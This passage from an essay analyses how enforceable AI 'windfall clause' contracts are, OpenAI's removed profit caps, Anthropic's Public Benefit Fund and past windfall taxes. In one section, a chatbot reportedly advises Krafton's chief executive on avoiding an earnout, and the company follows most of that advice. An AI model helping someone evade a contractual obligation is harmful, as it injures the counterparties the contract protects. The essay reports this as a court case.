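The seller's shareholders still won most of their case, because Johnson & Johnson had also broken an express promise to put as much effort into the robots as it normally put into its own priority devices. The final judgment was about $811 million. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that won the case, calls it the largest earnout award in Delaware's history. A company that earned just under 2% of GWP would owe more than 300 times that amount each year.

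English judges are even more reluctant to rely on good faith. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends that the contract begin by explaining its purpose, impose both general and specific duties of good faith, and forbid particular acts. The company might, for instance, have to give a day's notice before trading rights in its technology for another company's shares, so that the distributor could ask a judge to stop the deal. But a company can transfer software rights instantly, and one that meant to break the contract would not give notice.

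### Bridge's case that the remedies are too weak

Bridge thinks that if the company broke the contract anyway, an English court would often have no good remedy, and he considers this the most serious problem with the clause. He expects much the same difficulty in other countries whose law descends from England's.

The normal remedy is damages, which should put the distributor where it would have been if the company had kept its promise. English courts compensate only for losses that both sides could see were reasonably likely to follow from a breach. Lost windfall payments should meet that test, since they are the whole subject of the contract. Valuing payments that might never have fallen due is harder. A judge estimates the chance that the company would have owed them, but ignores that chance if it is no more than "remote speculation".

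In the 3% case above, a secret sale would cost the distributor future payments worth about $80 billion, and a sceptical judge could award nothing. Bridge suspects that claiming a company would soon earn more than 1% of world output would sound outlandish in court until it happened. The distributor would also need the company's technical records and private messages to prove its case, but managers could hold the important conversations outside the office.

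The alternative is specific performance, a court order to do what the contract says. English judges grant it only when damages would be inadequate, and they may well think damages are enough here because the clause is a promise to pay money. They do not grant it for a deed that gives the company nothing in return, and they will not force the company to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. So if a signatory sold its technology to such a buyer, the buyer would keep it and the distributor could claim only damages, which might be close to zero.

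The Insolvency Act lets an English court undo a deal a company made to put assets beyond the reach of people it owed. But the court can do this only if the company received significantly less than the assets were worth, so the distributor would again have to prove the value of a windfall that had not happened.

Bridge's argument is much weaker once the company has reported windfall profits, which he accepts judges would then have no reason to doubt. He also rules out suing for the money as a debt because the payments are too uncertain. That is true before a windfall, but afterwards the schedule fixes the sum, and the distributor could probably claim it as an ordinary unpaid debt without having to prove a loss. The clause is weakest in the years before a windfall, when a company can still move its technology elsewhere.

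### When breaking the contract is cheaper

Weak remedies give a company a reason to break its promise on purpose. Economists call this efficient breach: the company breaks the contract because it expects that to cost less than keeping it. Suppose a company with $2.53 trillion in profits owes $261 billion for the year. It has found a possible loophole and thinks it has a 60% chance of losing in court. Its lawyers would cost $5 billion. The expected cost of refusing to pay is

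(0.6 × $261 billion) + $5 billion = $161.6 billion

so the company saves $99.4 billion on average by fighting. With these figures, it should pay voluntarily only if its chance of losing is above 98%.

A company that reported the profits and simply refused to pay might well face such odds. At a 99% chance of losing, fighting would cost $263.4 billion, slightly more than paying. So efficient breach is mainly a danger when the company can plausibly argue that it owes nothing.

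The incentive grows if a single case could permanently end the company's obligation to pay. At a 10% discount rate, payments of $261 billion a year forever are worth about $2.6 trillion, so a 40% chance of escaping them is worth just over $1 trillion. But Bridge admits that he leaves out goodwill, political risk and the consciences of the people in charge. A company that had signed to avoid punitive taxes or seizure would risk both by refusing to pay.

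The contract could try to deter the company from fighting the claim by making it pay extra if it lost. In the one-year example, the extra charge would have to be about $166 billion to make fighting pointless. A charge of that size would probably fail, because English courts refuse to enforce a charge that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, and American courts also strike out penalties.

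A settlement may be the most likely outcome. If the distributor agreed with the company about the odds and also expected to spend $5 billion on lawyers, it would expect to gain $151.6 billion from a trial. Both sides would do better to settle for any amount between that and $161.6 billion, and the public would receive roughly 60% of what the company owed.

### Repairing the contract

Bridge proposes several fixes, none of which he considers foolproof. The contract could have a panel of experts, rather than sceptical judges, value the distributor's losses, and courts rarely overturn such valuations. But the company would want some AI sceptics on the panel, and even unbiased experts disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. The company would also know more about its own systems than the panel did, and could break the contract when it thought the panel's estimates were too low.

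The two sides could also state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, to stop the company from arguing otherwise later. Bridge thinks an English court would more likely than not reject such a statement as a disguised penalty. The statement would also be awkward for the directors, whose legal case for signing is easiest to make when a windfall looks remote.

If the company received something real in exchange for its promise, a court could order specific performance, but the exchange would not persuade a judge that damages were inadequate. Payment in shares might persuade the judge, because English courts treat some shares as unique when the claimant cannot buy them elsewhere, and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. Ordinary shares in a listed company would not qualify, so the company would have to create a special class.

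*England & Wales & Windfalls* notes that, by default, shareholders with 75% of the votes must approve a new class of shares. Google DeepMind could easily get that approval from Alphabet, but an independent company might not get it from its shareholders. Shares would also be worth little if the company had already moved its technology elsewhere. The shares would help the distributor most if it received them at the start and they included the right to block such a transfer.

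The contract could also state that the distributor is entitled to specific performance. Bridge doubts that English judges would feel bound by this, though it might influence a close case. Delaware judges give such terms more weight, as the South Korean games company Krafton found in March 2026. In 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus an earnout of up to $250 million, and promised to leave the studio's leaders in control during the earnout period. By mid-2025 it expected to owe about $192 million under the earnout.

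Krafton's chief executive looked for a way to avoid paying the earnout. According to Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Krafton's legal team warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders would not cancel it. He then asked a chatbot, which Fortune (2026) identifies as ChatGPT, and the company followed most of its advice. Krafton locked the studio out of its publishing platform and dismissed all three leaders. The judge quoted the conversations at length as evidence of the chief executive's motives.

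The court enforced the contract's specific-performance term because Krafton gave no persuasive reason to disregard it. The court reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time he had been out of office.

The ruling is encouraging for a distributor that wants to stop a company from moving its technology, since the court protected control of a unique asset and did not treat money as an adequate substitute. It is less useful for collecting an unpaid bill, because the judge left any damages for a later stage that the case never reached. On July 1, 2026, Krafton announced that the two sides had settled on undisclosed terms, according to the Korean news report *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026). Wilson, in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, reports that the reinstated chief executive stepped down again and the game's developers will receive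 much larger bonuses.

### Leike's argument about legal budgets

Jan Leike doubts that any amount of careful drafting would be enough to bind the company (*Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*, made public with his permission by Cullen O'Keefe, 2022). The drafters have to write the contract before anyone knows whether there will be a windfall, so they can justify spending only a tiny fraction of what might be at stake. If they spent $10 million, which Leike considers an insanely high budget, and the company later had $10 trillion to protect, it could outspend them a million to one. The company might also have new managers who cared less about the promise.

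Leike could not find a past legal fight that was nearly so unequal. In the McLibel case of the 1990s, McDonald's sued two activists over a leaflet. The activists had no legal aid and mostly represented themselves, spending about £30,000 over ten years. McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars, which is less than a thousand times as much. The activists lost, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the trial had been unfair because of the imbalance. Leike concludes there is no evidence that the legal system would work when one side outspends the other a million to one.

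His ratio compares the cost of writing the contract with the cost of fighting over it in court, but the distributor could spend heavily in court too. Leike credits the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the point that the beneficiaries would have as much reason to spend trillions as the company would, if they could raise the money. In the example above, the distributor could offer an investor 5% of anything it won in return for paying its $5 billion legal bill. At a 60% chance of winning, the investor could expect $7.8 billion back.

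Leike's other example supports this reply. American states sued the tobacco industry, which agreed to pay them $206 billion over 25 years. The states' lawyers, whose pay depended on the result, earned more than $8 billion. The prospect of a huge award attracted enough legal talent to take on a very rich industry.

In the replies to O'Keefe's post, Brad West argues that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a company has hired excellent lawyers and examined all the evidence, another trillion dollars will hardly improve its case, and the result will depend on the facts and the judge. That seems right about arguments in court, but it is less reassuring about loopholes, because a company could explore thousands of ways to restructure itself and would need only one to work.

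Paolo Bova, who led the study of AI races described earlier, expects that governments would also be much richer in a world with such profits and might help defend the clause, but he is unsure whether they would make it a priority.

O'Keefe is not convinced by Leike's critique, though he agrees that who would sue matters a great deal. He thinks the worst case would be a very large number of people who each had to sue separately. A single distributor, or a few, would have enough at stake to justify the expense. He strongly favours making the company pay the legal fees of those who try to enforce the clause. He would also borrow terms from loan agreements, such as duties to provide accounts and restrictions on where the company may be based. He would prefer to turn the right to payment into a financial security, which he thinks would probably be easier to enforce.

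With a single distributor, the company also has only one opponent to bribe, intimidate or persuade to settle cheaply. The contract could reduce that risk by giving an independent watchdog its own right to sue, as Geoffrey Manne proposes for charities, and by requiring the watchdog's consent to any settlement.

### If the company outgrows the courts

These arguments depend on the company obeying a judgment against it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful actors in the world. It might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers, or use its own AI to find flaws in the contract. They think that by taking some of the company's money, the clause would reduce this danger slightly but could not remove it.

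A company could lawfully escape its obligation by lobbying for a statute that cancelled it. Delaware's legislature can act quickly, as it did when it amended the state's company law within months of the first *Moelis* ruling. The US Constitution limits the power of states to interfere with existing contracts, but that limit does not apply to Congress.

*The Windfall Clause* suggests choosing courts that are stable, enforce their judgments well and have wide reach. Reach matters because a court can seize only assets within its jurisdiction. If a company's data centres and bank accounts were in the United States, a judgment from Singapore would have little effect until an American court agreed to enforce it. The company could make enforcement easier by keeping some assets in several countries from the start, though it would have to be willing to leave them there.

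The report also proposes that the distributor have access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. If AI did most legal work, the company might otherwise have much better legal help than anyone else. But the distributor would need that access during a lawsuit, when the company would have the most reason to cut it off, and it would be relying on its opponent's system for advice. A rival's AI would be safer if it were nearly as good, and the contract could require the company to pay for that instead.

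Another proposed safeguard is to give the distributor an ownership stake in the company. If an independent trustee held the shares before any windfall, the company could not keep them from the distributor simply by refusing to hand them over. As a shareholder, the distributor could also inspect some of the company's records, which would help it spot a breach. It would still have to go to court if the directors refused to pay dividends or moved the business elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that no contract can solve this problem by itself, because whether courts can still restrain the most powerful companies depends on much more than the clause.

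## What AI companies have actually promised

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. A company could have signed one privately, but it would have missed out on the goodwill that is one of the main reasons to sign. OpenAI once had a rule that closely resembled the clause, and abolished it before paying anything under it. Anthropic has set aside shares for the public benefit, but it still owns the fund that holds them.

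### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It soon concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing, more than it could expect from donors, so in March 2019 it created a company that could take investment. Investors and employees would share in the profits only up to a limit. For the first round of investors the limit was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Everything beyond the limits would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

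OpenAI said at the time that, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. The cap was therefore meant for much the same case as the windfall clause, in which a company makes extreme profits. In that case, the cap would have shared far more than the 2020 schedule because, like Bostrom's original sketch, it left shareholders nothing above the ceiling.

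Suppose the limits had added up to $2 trillion, an illustrative figure, and the company had then earned and paid out $2.56 trillion a year, or 2% of gross world product (GWP). Investors and staff would have reached their limits in just over nine months. After that, the nonprofit would have received the full $2.56 trillion every year, almost ten times what the company would owe under the 2020 schedule.

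That result assumes the limits stayed fixed. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the $2 trillion would have grown to about $31 trillion after 15 years, and the company would then have needed 12 years of such profits to reach it. Even without the later restructuring, the cap might have been too high to matter by the time a windfall arrived.

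### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI removed its limits on investors' returns on October 28, 2025. Its operating company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion at the time, so it would have to be worth about $5 trillion in 2040, assuming it issues few new shares. A company priced at ten times its profits would reach that value with profits of $500 billion, about 0.2% of the $227 trillion world economy projected for that year. The warrant could therefore pay out when profits were well below the windfall line. But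 when OpenAI announced the warrant, it promised only "significant additional equity" without giving a number, so the public could not tell how much of the lost upside the warrant restored.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the change. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees in May 2025 that capped profits had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. Investors also wanted ordinary shares, and part of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring. OpenAI also argued that a large stake would make the foundation one of the best-funded charities in the world.

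The argument about funding is a good one at ordinary levels of profit. If the company earned $100 billion a year, investors would take 20 years to reach limits of $2 trillion, and the nonprofit might wait that long for its first large payment. A 26% stake gives it a claim on $26 billion a year from the start. But the nonprofit does worse with the stake in the less likely case of extreme profits, which is the case a windfall clause is meant for. At profits of $2.56 trillion a year, the stake gives it a claim on $666 billion, about a quarter of what it would have received once investors reached their limits.

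Altman's point about competition is less convincing. If competition makes extreme returns unlikely, a cap on those returns costs investors very little, and they have little reason to demand its removal. But the cap did have practical drawbacks, because shares with different ceilings are hard to value and trade. That matters to a company that plans to list on a stock exchange.

Former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, opposed an earlier version of the plan in an April 2025 open letter, *Not for Private Gain*. They argued that the plan would give investors profits and control that the nonprofit was supposed to hold for the public. A few weeks later, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control, but it went ahead with removing the caps.

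### What the attorneys general did

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could stop the company's nonprofit from giving up its assets. Both offices examined the plan for about a year and let it proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions.

Under those conditions, the foundation appoints and can remove the operating company's directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. OpenAI also has to give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

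These concessions are substantial, but they concern control and safety. Neither attorney general made OpenAI keep a limit on investors' returns. The two were the only outsiders with clear authority to defend the nonprofit's claim to extreme profits, and they accepted a fixed stake in its place. The bargain was defensible, because the charity might otherwise have waited decades for its money. It also suggests that a public official may well choose a claim worth $130 billion now over a remote one worth trillions.

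### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued to undo the change. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of misusing $38 million he had given to support a lab working for the benefit of humanity, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reports that if Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's foundation. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

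OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's money had come without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. They also argued that he had sued too late. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that Musk had missed the three-year time limit. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely, without any ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal, and the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

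The profit caps were central to the dispute over whether Musk had sued too late. He filed his suit in 2024. OpenAI argued that the time limit had started running long before, because his direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and the caps were removed. The caps did not formally end until 2025, but the 2023 date fits reports that OpenAI had already agreed to loosen them.

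When a company abandons a promise all at once, its opponents can easily tell when to sue. If it weakens the promise gradually, each step may look too small to fight over, and by the last one a court may hold that the time to object has passed. A windfall clause would be less vulnerable to this problem than Musk's claim was, because it would state exactly what the company owed, and each missed payment would normally have its own time limit for suing. The risk would come from earlier changes to the clause, such as an amendment that raised the profit thresholds.

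### How long the promises lasted

OpenAI's first promise, to work as a nonprofit without needing to earn a return, lasted a little over three years. Its second, the profit cap, lasted just over six and a half years, and OpenAI had reportedly agreed to loosen it after four. A windfall clause might have to stay in force for several decades before it paid out a large sum. One company's record can't establish a general rule, but OpenAI's is the closest precedent, and it dropped its promises before it made large profits.

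OpenAI could not finance its growth on the original terms, and investors pressed for better ones. Investors could make the same demand of a company bound by a windfall clause. The company would then ask the distributor to accept less, and it would have a good argument, since a company that cannot raise money will never earn a windfall.

When OpenAI restructured, nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the operating company's board, so mostly the same people represented both sides. An independent distributor could refuse to change the terms, or demand something valuable in exchange. OpenAI's history is therefore better evidence against relying on a company's promise to its own affiliate than against relying on its contract with an outsider.

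### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on October 18, 2026, a month before it went public. Unlike the cap, the fund holds shares from the start, whether or not Anthropic makes extreme profits. Anthropic said the initial 5% was subject to stockholder approval. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a commentary from a site that discloses that it is built with Claude, compares the announcement with the registration statement of October 26. In that statement, Anthropic said it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares and did not mention a vote. It is unclear whether stockholders ever voted on the fund.

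Anthropic's board may add shares worth up to 2% of the company to the stake each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the price in the public offering. To keep a brief jump from counting, the price must have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the ten days before the contribution must also be above it. Even when these conditions are met, Anthropic has not promised to add shares. It wrote that the board "may, in its discretion" do so.

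Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, so the fund's shares do not count as outstanding in Anthropic's accounts, and any dividend on them would stay within the group. The public gains nothing until the fund gives away shares or money. Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides on every distribution and may also transfer or sell the shares.

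That board is more independent than most. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of the directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), that majority is four of seven, and the existing trustees choose new ones. The co-founders hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the general vote, which lets them elect the other three directors. So trustees who don't profit from keeping the fund's shares elect most of the directors who decide about the fund.

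Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is less reassured. On his reading, the founders will largely run the company through their special share and can overrule the trust if employees side with them. In any case, the trust was designed to oversee Anthropic as a whole, and nobody has appointed it to represent the people who might receive the fund's money.

### What has happened since the listing

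Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in the November listing (Anthropic, 2026), which makes $124.50 the first milestone at which the board may add to the fund. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and at $88.91 the next. The price would have to rise 40% from there to reach the milestone, and because of the 90-day rule the board could not act on it before spring 2027.

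At $88.91 each, the fund's shares, which Anthropic has earmarked for the public, are worth about $75 billion. That is more than the $55 billion that a windfall clause on the 2020 schedule would be expected to cost Anthropic today if the company had a 3% chance of earning 2% of GWP a year, starting in five years. However, Anthropic still controls all of the shares, whereas the clause would bind it to an outsider.

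The listing reduced the fund's percentage. Anthropic calculated the 5% from its share count on June 30. It has since issued about 1.1 billion new shares to the public and another 313 million to seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia. If nothing else changed, the fund's stake is now at most about 4.6%. Later share sales will reduce it further unless the board adds to it.

O'Keefe and colleagues worried that investors would prefer companies that had not signed a clause, and the listing also offers some evidence on this. Anthropic disclosed its fund, a gift of about 5%, before the sale and still raised about $117 billion after expenses. The finance professor Jay Ritter told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the early announcement helped investors "know what they're buying". But nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the fund, and a clause would take more in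 the outcomes these investors are hoping for.

### Criticism of the fund, and Anthropic's explanation

Most outside criticism has been about the commitment's vagueness. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that it was hard to discuss because it was "all so abstract". He recommended supporting effective nonprofits that already exist, and warned Anthropic not to assume that expertise in technology brings wisdom about charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, thought the announcement was more a statement of future intent than an action. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favour while it kept control and resisted disclosure.

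The choice of an LLC partly supports these complaints. A private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, which for $75 billion would be about $3.8 billion. An LLC has no such minimum, so it could hold its shares for decades without giving anything away. It also has to disclose less.

Anthropic says the LLC lets it switch between different forms of giving. Mittendorf agrees that an LLC can make payments to individuals that an ordinary charity could not, and cash for people who lose their jobs to AI might well be such a payment. He adds that such spending is a grey area because it is harder to tell how the public benefits. Anthropic gets no immediate tax advantage, since it can claim a deduction only when the shares reach a public charity.

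Anthropic has promised more detail on the fund's structure and governance in the coming months, and has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political donations. Flexibility is a fair reason to avoid the rules for foundations, but it doesn't explain why the company has to own the fund. If Anthropic adopted a minimum annual payout and gave an independent board the power to enforce it, it could answer most of its critics and still be free to pay individuals.

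### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic's founders have made a separate, older promise. Fortune (2026) reports that all seven have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Anthropic's own wording is 80% of their equity holdings, which is narrower, but the difference is small because their wealth is mostly Anthropic shares.

Employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic matches what they give. About half take part, and the matching cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting the founders' pledges, the employees' pledges and match, and the new fund. Token Runner points out that only 5 percentage points of that 20% were new in October, and that Anthropic has not said how the other 15 are divided between the founders and the employee programme.

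The founders' pledges could be worth more than the fund, but they are promises by individuals about their own property. Each founder can choose the causes, which don't have to involve AI or unemployment. If a founder has not named a recipient, it is hard to see who could sue over an unkept pledge. A founder could also die, divorce or change their mind before giving. But the founders don't need anyone's permission to give, and no shareholder can challenge their gifts.

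### OpenAI's proposals and other offers

OpenAI's newer ideas mostly concern what governments might do. In April 2026 it proposed a Public Wealth Fund with a stake in growth from AI across many companies. The fund would invest in a range of assets and pay the returns directly to people, whether or not they owned any investments. Altman has discussed public ownership with lawmakers of both parties. Fortune (2026) reports that he met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a plan for the public to own part of companies like OpenAI through a public fund that would hold their stock.

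OpenAI has not committed a specific number of its shares to such a fund. At its last reported valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company would be worth about $43 billion, or about $125 for each person in the United States. People in other countries would receive nothing from a national fund unless its designers included them.

The OpenAI Foundation is closer to having money to spend. Earlier this year, as it expanded its grant-making, it committed $1 billion, less than 1% of what its stake was worth at the restructuring. OpenAI plans to go public next year, which would make it easier for the foundation to sell shares to fund more grants.

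Elon Musk, who has tended to avoid traditional philanthropy, pledged in October to donate some of his shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's economic effects. Its Claude Corps also places paid fellows in at least 400 nonprofits, and each nonprofit receives $10,000 and free use of Claude. These programmes can help people now, but their size does not depend on how much Anthropic eventually earns.

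### A stake compared with the payment schedule

A 5% stake and the 2020 schedule can be compared directly by asking what share of a year's profits each one claims. The calculation ignores tax and dilution, and treats the stake as if an independent body held it. With profits p as a percentage of GWP, the two claims are equal in the schedule's 20% bracket when

0.05 × p = 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1)

which gives p ≈ 1.27. In today's $128 trillion world economy that is a profit of about $1.63 trillion. Below that level the stake claims more, and above it the schedule does. The table adds a 26% stake, the size of the OpenAI Foundation's holding at the restructuring.

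| Profits (% of GWP) | Profits in dollars | 5% stake | 2020 schedule | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $128 billion | $6.4 billion | $0 | $33 billion |
| 0.5 | $640 billion | $32 billion | $5.1 billion | $166 billion |
| 1 | $1.28 trillion | $64 billion | $11.5 billion | $333 billion |
| 1.27 | $1.63 trillion | $81 billion | $81 billion | $424 billion |
| 2 | $2.56 trillion | $128 billion | $268 billion | $666 billion |
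| 5 | $6.4 trillion | $320 billion | $1.04 trillion | $1.66 trillion |
| 20 | $25.6 trillion | $1.28 trillion | $8.72 trillion | $6.66 trillion |

A 5% stake is the larger promise at every level of profit seen so far, because no company has earned even a fifth of the profits at which the schedule would require more. If every company gave a 5% stake, the total owed would also be the same however many companies shared the profits, as with any flat rate.

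A 26% stake carries a claim to more of the profits than the schedule would require until profits reach about 13.3% of GWP, or $17 trillion. If every pledge behind Anthropic's 20% figure were fulfilled and the recipients kept the shares, their claim would exceed the schedule's requirement up to about 10.6% of GWP. On paper, both companies have offered more than O'Keefe and colleagues asked for, except at the most extreme levels of profit.

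Anthropic's milestones could also make its fund more like the schedule, by increasing the fund's share as the company succeeds. Suppose the share price rose to 20 times the offering price, which would value the company at roughly $30 trillion, counting shares under option. The company would have passed seven milestones. If the board had contributed the maximum each time and issued few other shares, the fund would own about 17% of the company. If profits were 2% of GWP, the fund's claim would be about $443 billion a year. If the board had never used its discretion, the claim would be $128 billion, less than half of what the company would owe under the schedule.

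The figures for the stakes measure claims on profit, not cash. A signatory to the clause would owe its payment every year, even if it reinvested everything else, whereas a shareholder receives money only when the company pays a dividend or someone buys the shares. Mowshowitz heads his discussion of Anthropic's dividend policy "There Will Be No Dividends", so for now the fund would have to sell or donate shares to help anyone.

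Selling the shares would pay for help early, perhaps while workers were losing their jobs and long before any company earned 1% of GWP. But the fund would give up its claim on later profits with each share it sold. If it sold everything at today's price and spent the $75 billion, the buyers would get its share of any windfall Anthropic earned ten years later.

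## How the clause compares with a compulsory windfall tax

A windfall tax, or excess profits tax, is a tax on profits above the level a government treats as normal, and companies must pay it whether or not they consent. Governments have levied such taxes for more than a century, so there is a record of how much they raise, but there is no such record yet for windfall clauses.

### How a windfall tax works

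To set a windfall tax, the government has to decide how much profit is normal. *Excess Profit Taxes* (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022) describes the two methods that most countries used during the world wars. One treats a fixed return on a company's capital, often 5% to 10%, as normal. The other uses the company's average profit in the years before the war.

How a government defines excess profit can greatly change the tax bill. Suppose a company has $500 billion of capital, earned $150 billion a year before a boom and now earns $200 billion. If the government treats an 8% return on capital as normal, $40 billion is normal profit and $160 billion is excess, so a 50% tax takes $80 billion. If it treats past profits as normal, only $50 billion is excess and the tax takes $25 billion. For OpenAI or Anthropic, which have made losses, the second method would treat nearly any profit as excess.

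The government also has to choose whether to tax past or future profits. The Institute for Government's *Windfall taxes* explains that a one-off tax on past profits should, in theory, do much less economic damage than one announced in advance, because a company cannot change what it has already earned. But many people consider it unfair to change the rules afterwards, and companies may suspect that the government will do it again.

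The usual moral argument for a windfall tax is that the company did little to earn the gain. That describes the gains governments have mostly taxed, from wars, shortages and cheap privatisations, better than it describes an AI windfall, which would come partly from the company's own research and investment. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that the public has a claim to some of the return because it has also paid for AI, through basic research, the education of engineers and much of the infrastructure.

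### What past windfall taxes raised

The wartime taxes raised the most. In the United States, the 1918 law made each company calculate two taxes and pay the larger. One charged 30% and then 65% on profits above $3,000 plus 8% of capital, and the other charged 80% on profits above the pre-war average, with an adjustment for new capital. When Congress revived the tax in 1940, it let companies use whichever method gave the smaller bill, at rates ranging from 30% to 95%. In 1943 the tax supplied about 22% of federal receipts, or 2.2% of GDP. A single signatory would have to earn nearly 11% of gross world product for a windfall clause to collect 2.2% of it.

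Britain's windfall tax supplied 32% of government revenue in 1918, when the rate was 80%. British companies' average return on equity after tax still rose from 9.8% before the war to 14.8% during it, according to research cited by Hebous and colleagues.

Peacetime windfall taxes have a more mixed record, as the table shows.

| Tax | Official forecast | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| US crude oil tax, 1980 | $393 billion by 1990 | $80 billion |
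| UK utilities tax, 1997 | £5.2 billion | £2.6 billion in the first year, with the same due in the second |
| UK Energy Profits Levy, 2022 | £41.6 billion by March 2028 | about £11.5 billion by March 2026 |
| EU solidarity contribution, 2022 | €25 billion | €26.2 billion by June 2024 |

The US crude oil tax was really a tax on sales, charged on the gap between the market price of a barrel and a base price that rose with inflation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, forecasters had expected oil prices to keep rising, but the average world price fell from about $32 a barrel in 1980 to $13 in 1988. The tax raised 81% of the forecast revenue in 1981, 13% in 1985 and almost nothing in 1987.

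The Treasury gained less than the full $80 billion. Oil companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, which reduced their income tax by about $37 billion, and some of the rest came from oil on the government's own land. The net gain was about $38 billion, or 17% of the $223 billion forecast. Congress had set a net target of $227.3 billion, according to the IRS, the US tax authority, and planned to start phasing out the tax in January 1988 if the tax had met that target by then.

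Britain based its 1997 windfall tax on past profits. The government valued each privatised utility at nine times its average annual profit in the years after its sale, subtracted the price at which the state had sold it, and took 23% of the difference. A company sold for £1 billion that then earned £200 million a year would have owed £184 million. Ministers told Parliament in November 1997 that they expected the tax to raise £5.2 billion in total, according to Hansard (1997), the official record of debates. Hansard's *Windfall levy* records that the first instalment raised exactly half of that amount.

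The Energy Profits Levy on North Sea oil and gas has been much less predictable. When the UK government announced the levy in May 2022, it expected to raise £5 billion in the first year. The government's *Statistics of government revenues from UK oil and gas production September 2024* (2024) put receipts at £2.6 billion for 2022–23 and £3.6 billion for 2023–24. Receipts fell to £2.9 billion and then £2.5 billion in the next two years, according to RSM UK's *Higher oil price drives hike in fuel duty revenues* (2026).

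The £41.6 billion forecast, which HM Treasury gave to Parliament, dates from November 2022, when gas was extremely expensive. By December 2025 the government had collected about £11 billion and expected only another £8.5 billion by March 2031, according to HM Treasury's *Offshore Industry* (2025). That total is less than half the original forecast, despite a longer period and a higher rate.

The EU's solidarity contribution applied to oil, gas, coal and refining companies. Unless they had an equivalent tax, governments had to charge at least 33% on the part of a company's 2022 or 2023 profits that was more than 20% above its average for 2018 to 2021. The European Commission's *Report on Chapter III of Council Regulation (EU) No 2022/1854* (2025) projected final revenue of €28.7 billion, which was more than originally forecast but less than a tenth of the roughly €340 billion that EU governments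 spent on energy support over the two years.

The taxes that met their forecasts applied wholly or largely to profits that companies had already earned, or were well on the way to earning, when officials made the estimates. The two that fell far short depended on oil and gas prices years into the future. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but an AI windfall would be even harder to predict than the price of oil. A government that passed an AI windfall tax early should not plan its budget around the revenue.

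### Who has to pay

A windfall tax can cover companies that would never sign a clause. Suppose an AI developer earns 2% of GWP, its chip supplier earns 1.5% and a cloud company earns 1%. A tax using the 2020 schedule would collect about $419 billion from the three companies. A clause would collect $268 billion if only the developer had signed it, and $11.5 billion if only the cloud company had.

A law also removes the disadvantage that a signatory faces when it raises money, except against rivals in countries without the tax.

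Governments have much stronger powers to collect money than a private distributor does. A tax authority can demand records, assess what a company owes, add penalties and seize assets, and it doesn't have to show that anyone made a binding promise. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues accept that compliance might be better with a tax. A company with windfall profits could still hire the best tax lawyers, but the tax authority would already have staff, legal powers and a steady income.

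### Which countries benefit

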